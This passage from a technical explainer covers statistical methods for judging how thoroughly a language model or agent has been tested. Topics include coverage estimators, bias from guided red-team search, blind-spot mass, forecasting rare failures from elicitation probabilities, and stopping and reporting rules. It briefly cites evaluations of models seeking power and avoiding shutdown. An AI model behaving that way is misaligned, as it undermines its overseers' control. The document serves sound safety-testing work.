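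The estimate of missing units tends to be too low, especially if many of them are extremely rare, so it is best to read an estimate of nine as "at least nine or so".

When a test can reach several units at once, the ratio estimates the number of new units per test, which can be higher than the chance that a test reaches anything new. If one unusual agent run contains three new pairs of tool calls, all three count as seen once, although only one test was new. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this overestimate in software, where reaching one piece of code often means reaching several others. For a set of prompts, the tester can instead count the tests that contain at least one unit found in no other test, and divide by *n*.

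### What the estimates assume

Both the 0.6 and the 0.15 percent depend on the same conditions:

- The tests are independent draws from one distribution, and the next prompt comes from that distribution too.
- The tester fixed the coverage units and the rule for failures before seeing the answers.
- The judge recognises the failures. If it misses one in ten, the limit of 0.15 percent rises to about 0.17 percent.

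The statistics can handle answers that vary by chance. Böhme distinguishes programs that give such answers from programs that change as testing proceeds. An agent that remembers earlier sessions changes in this way, so the tester has to reset its memory, files and accounts before every test.

Near-copies are a more common problem. If the 2,000 prompts are 100 scenarios with 20 rewordings each, and the model behaves the same way on all versions of a scenario, there are only 100 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 percent, twenty times what it would be with 2,000 independent tests.

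#### How feedback distorts the estimate

A guided search breaks the first condition by design, because it chooses new tests based on earlier results. Suppose it generates 20 variants of the prompt behind each of nine of the 12 units seen once. If most variants reproduce the same behaviour and none shows anything new, only three units have still been seen only once, and the total is 2,180 tests. The estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.14 percent, although the added tests provide no information about prompts elsewhere.

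A fuzzer that builds on its earlier finds can also get closer to a failure as it runs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) stress that the probability of discovering a particular error then increases over time, which they call *adaptive bias*. A formula that assumes a constant probability can therefore underestimate the remaining risk.

The practical effect of this is less clear. Böhme tested his estimators on AFL, which uses feedback, in runs on six programs totalling 8.2 months. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of tests grew. But AFL runs millions of tests, while a prompt search may have only a few thousand. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues are more pessimistic about the related problem of estimating the highest coverage a fuzzer can reach. They state that adaptive bias prevents accurate estimates.

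Researchers have proposed several corrections. The 2021 paper by Böhme and his co-authors introduced two new classes of estimator for adaptive fuzzers. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) proposes a way to predict when the discovery rate will fall below a chosen threshold, such as ten new branches in 15 minutes.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard method from survey statistics, gives less weight to the kinds of prompts that the search tested too often. If prompts with an objecting user make up 80 percent of the tests but would make up 20 percent of a random sample, each counts as a quarter of a test. Using the estimator requires knowing how likely the search was to try each prompt, and every prompt must have had some chance of being tried. When a language model writes the variants, those probabilities are usually unknown.

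A simpler option for prompts is to pause the search, draw 500 new prompts independently from the distribution of interest, and count how many reach a unit that no earlier test reached. If three do, the chance that another such prompt would do so is about 0.6 percent. Bias in the earlier tests doesn't bias this estimate, because those tests only determine which units count as new. At five seconds per answer, this takes about 42 minutes.

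### Behaviour with too few tests

A unit that one test has reached is no longer new, but one test says little about how often the model fails there. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to situations with fewer than τ examples, where the user chooses τ. With *P*(*x*) as the share of real use that falls in situation *x*, and *N*(*x*) as the number of examples of it,

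blind-spot mass = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over all *x* with *N*(*x*) < τ.

When τ is 1, this is the share of use that falls in untested situations, and *f*₁/*n* estimates it. When τ is 2, it also includes situations with a single test, and the estimate becomes (*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*. If we treat the units in the running example as situations, the second estimate is (12 + 16)/2,000, or 1.4 percent.

This result means we can't tell from a good score how often the model fails in the 1.4 percent of use outside the well-tested situations. Suppose it fails 0.1 percent of the time in the well-tested situations. Its overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.1 percent, if it never fails elsewhere, to about 1.5 percent, if it always does.

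Pal and colleagues applied the measure to motion data from wearable sensors and to records of 275 hospital admissions. With τ set to 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95 percent in both. They take the match as evidence that the problem is general, but the measure depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. When they divided another set of motion data into 78 situations instead of 14, the blind-spot mass rose. With a fine enough division, any dataset would score nearly 100 percent.

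The published figures also leave out the share of use in situations with no examples, which is what a tester would most like to know. Pal and colleagues estimated each situation's share of use from its count in the data, so a situation with no examples got zero. With τ set to 1, this method always gives a blind-spot mass of zero, however much is missing. The estimate based on *f*₁ doesn't have this fault.

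*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) extends the measure to pairs of a situation and the next action, which is closer to what an agent tester needs. For example, an office agent may have had many tests in which a search found two people with the same job title, but very few in which it then sent the email without asking. The data came from a company's records of more than 250,000 purchasing cases. Adding details such as the order's value increased the number of situations from 42 to 668. The blind mass was 1.65 percent for pairs seen fewer than 50 times and 12.5 percent for pairs seen fewer than 1,000 times. The agent was a simple program that repeated the most common past action, so nobody yet knows how well the measure predicts a language model's failures.

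### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A limit of 0.15 percent may be far too loose for a model with many users. At that rate, a model that receives a million prompts a day could produce 1,500 failures daily. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need three million passes in a row, which would take 174 days at five seconds per answer.

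Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour. A prompt that passes 99 times in 100 is then different from one that always passes. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
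2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score that one prompt in 100,000, say, would exceed, and convert that back to a probability.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts suggests that one prompt in 100 makes the model fail at least 0.1 percent of the time, and one in 1,000 makes it fail at least 1 percent of the time. On a straight line, −ln *p* shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

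| One prompt in | Makes the model fail at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% of the time (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 26% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of a large number of answers shows the behaviour. This chance can be high even if no prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

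They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average.

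In a test of multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the sample has made the model choose the bad answer more than half the time, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points.

#### When the forecast is too low

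The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tests. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the prompts for a given substance from the same instruction, so the assumption held by design. Real users write less uniform prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

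This can happen when the sample is missing a dangerous kind of prompt. If such prompts make up one in 1,000, a sample of 250 has a 78 percent chance of containing none, while a later set of 2,050 has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. When the sample contains none, the line describes only the milder prompts. Risk can also grow faster than a straight line beyond the sample's range. Chance errors in the ten highest scores usually make the forecast overestimate the risk instead, but they can't be relied on to offset a missing category.

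Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. This is useful for developers, but it doesn't help someone who has to test a model as it is.

Two other projects work on related parts of the problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates a risk for each prompt and uses these estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If paraphrases of the same request were among both the known and the unseen prompts, the task was easier than forecasting for new requests. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* aims to measure rare behaviour with fewer sampled answers, and reports needing 30 times fewer on one small model. That saving would matter because sampling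 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts means generating a million answers.

For now, these forecasts are better for spotting a risk that grows quickly with use than for certifying that a risk is small. A forecast that the worst prompt in 100,000 will cause a failure 13 percent of the time is a good reason to investigate. A forecast of low risk deserves less trust, because the sample may have lacked the kind of prompt that causes the failure.

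### Failure rates in ordinary use

Guided search and minimisation both change the mix of prompts, so the share that fail afterwards is almost no guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose four of 2,000 random prompts from real use fail, or 0.2 percent. The tester reduces the 2,000 prompts to 40 with the same coverage, including all four failures, which raises the share to 10 percent. A guided search then adds 60 new failing prompts, so 64 of the 100 prompts now fail even though the model has not changed.

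The distortion depends on how long the search ran, what it rewarded and which prompts minimisation removed, so the tester can't correct for it by dividing by a fixed factor. Jones and colleagues also warn that optimised search can find cases too rare to come up in practice, while missing others because it searched the wrong kind of prompt.

A separate random sample gives a usable estimate of the failure rate. The tester first defines the type of use, such as English-language conversations with a customer-service agent in September, then draws prompts from it at random. These prompts must not be used in the search or to train the model. For example, four failures in 2,000 prompts give an estimated rate of 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent.

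If the tester can't sample from all use at once but knows how it divides into categories, a weighted average also works:

| Category | Share of use | Failure rate in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Homework help | 60% | 1% |
| Customer service | 35% | 0% |
| Office work | 5% | 8% |

The overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.05 × 8 = 1 percent. A grid with the same number of prompts in each category would give 3 percent, because office work would make up a third of the prompts but only 5 percent of use. The prompts within each category still have to be typical ones, because weighting the categories doesn't correct for a search that has filled the set with failures.

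Random samples are poor at finding rare failures, so it makes sense to budget for guided search as well. A failure that occurs once in 50,000 prompts has only a 4 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,000.

### When to stop and what to report

The most common stopping rule is that the money runs out. A better one separates the search for new kinds of failure from the measurement of the failure rate:

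1. Before starting, write down the coverage units, the rule for failures, the distribution that represents ordinary use, the highest acceptable failure rate and the budget.
2. After each round of search, draw 500 fresh prompts from that distribution. End the search when, in two rounds running, no more than two of them reach a new unit and the search itself has found no new type of confirmed failure.
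3. Then draw a new random sample to measure the failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a limit, the sample needs about three divided by that limit, all passing. For a limit of 0.1 percent, that means 3,000 prompts.

If 1 percent of prompts would still show something new, the coverage condition in step 2 has about a 1.5 percent chance of being met in any pair of consecutive rounds. Because the condition is checked repeatedly, the chance rises to about 12 percent over ten rounds. A cautious tester could require three consecutive rounds with nothing new instead of two.

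Step 3 can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02 percent, a fifth of the limit, has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 prompts. Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 prompts gives the same assurance and reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting that model to 13 percent. The tester has to choose between these plans before testing. If the developer changes the model in response to the result, the next measurement needs a new sample.

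A reader can judge the result only if the report states at least these figures:

- The number of prompts and of answers, and how many of each came from guided search and from random sampling.
- Input, response and failure coverage as separate figures, with the list of units behind each.
- The number of distinct confirmed failures, how the tester decided that two were distinct, and the judge's error rates on answers that people labelled.
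- The number of fresh prompts that reached a new unit in each of the last few rounds.
- The failure rate in the random sample, with its interval, the source and dates of the prompts, and the exact version of the model.
- The size of the set before and after minimisation, and what the minimisation preserved.
- The reason for stopping, including whether the budget ran out first.
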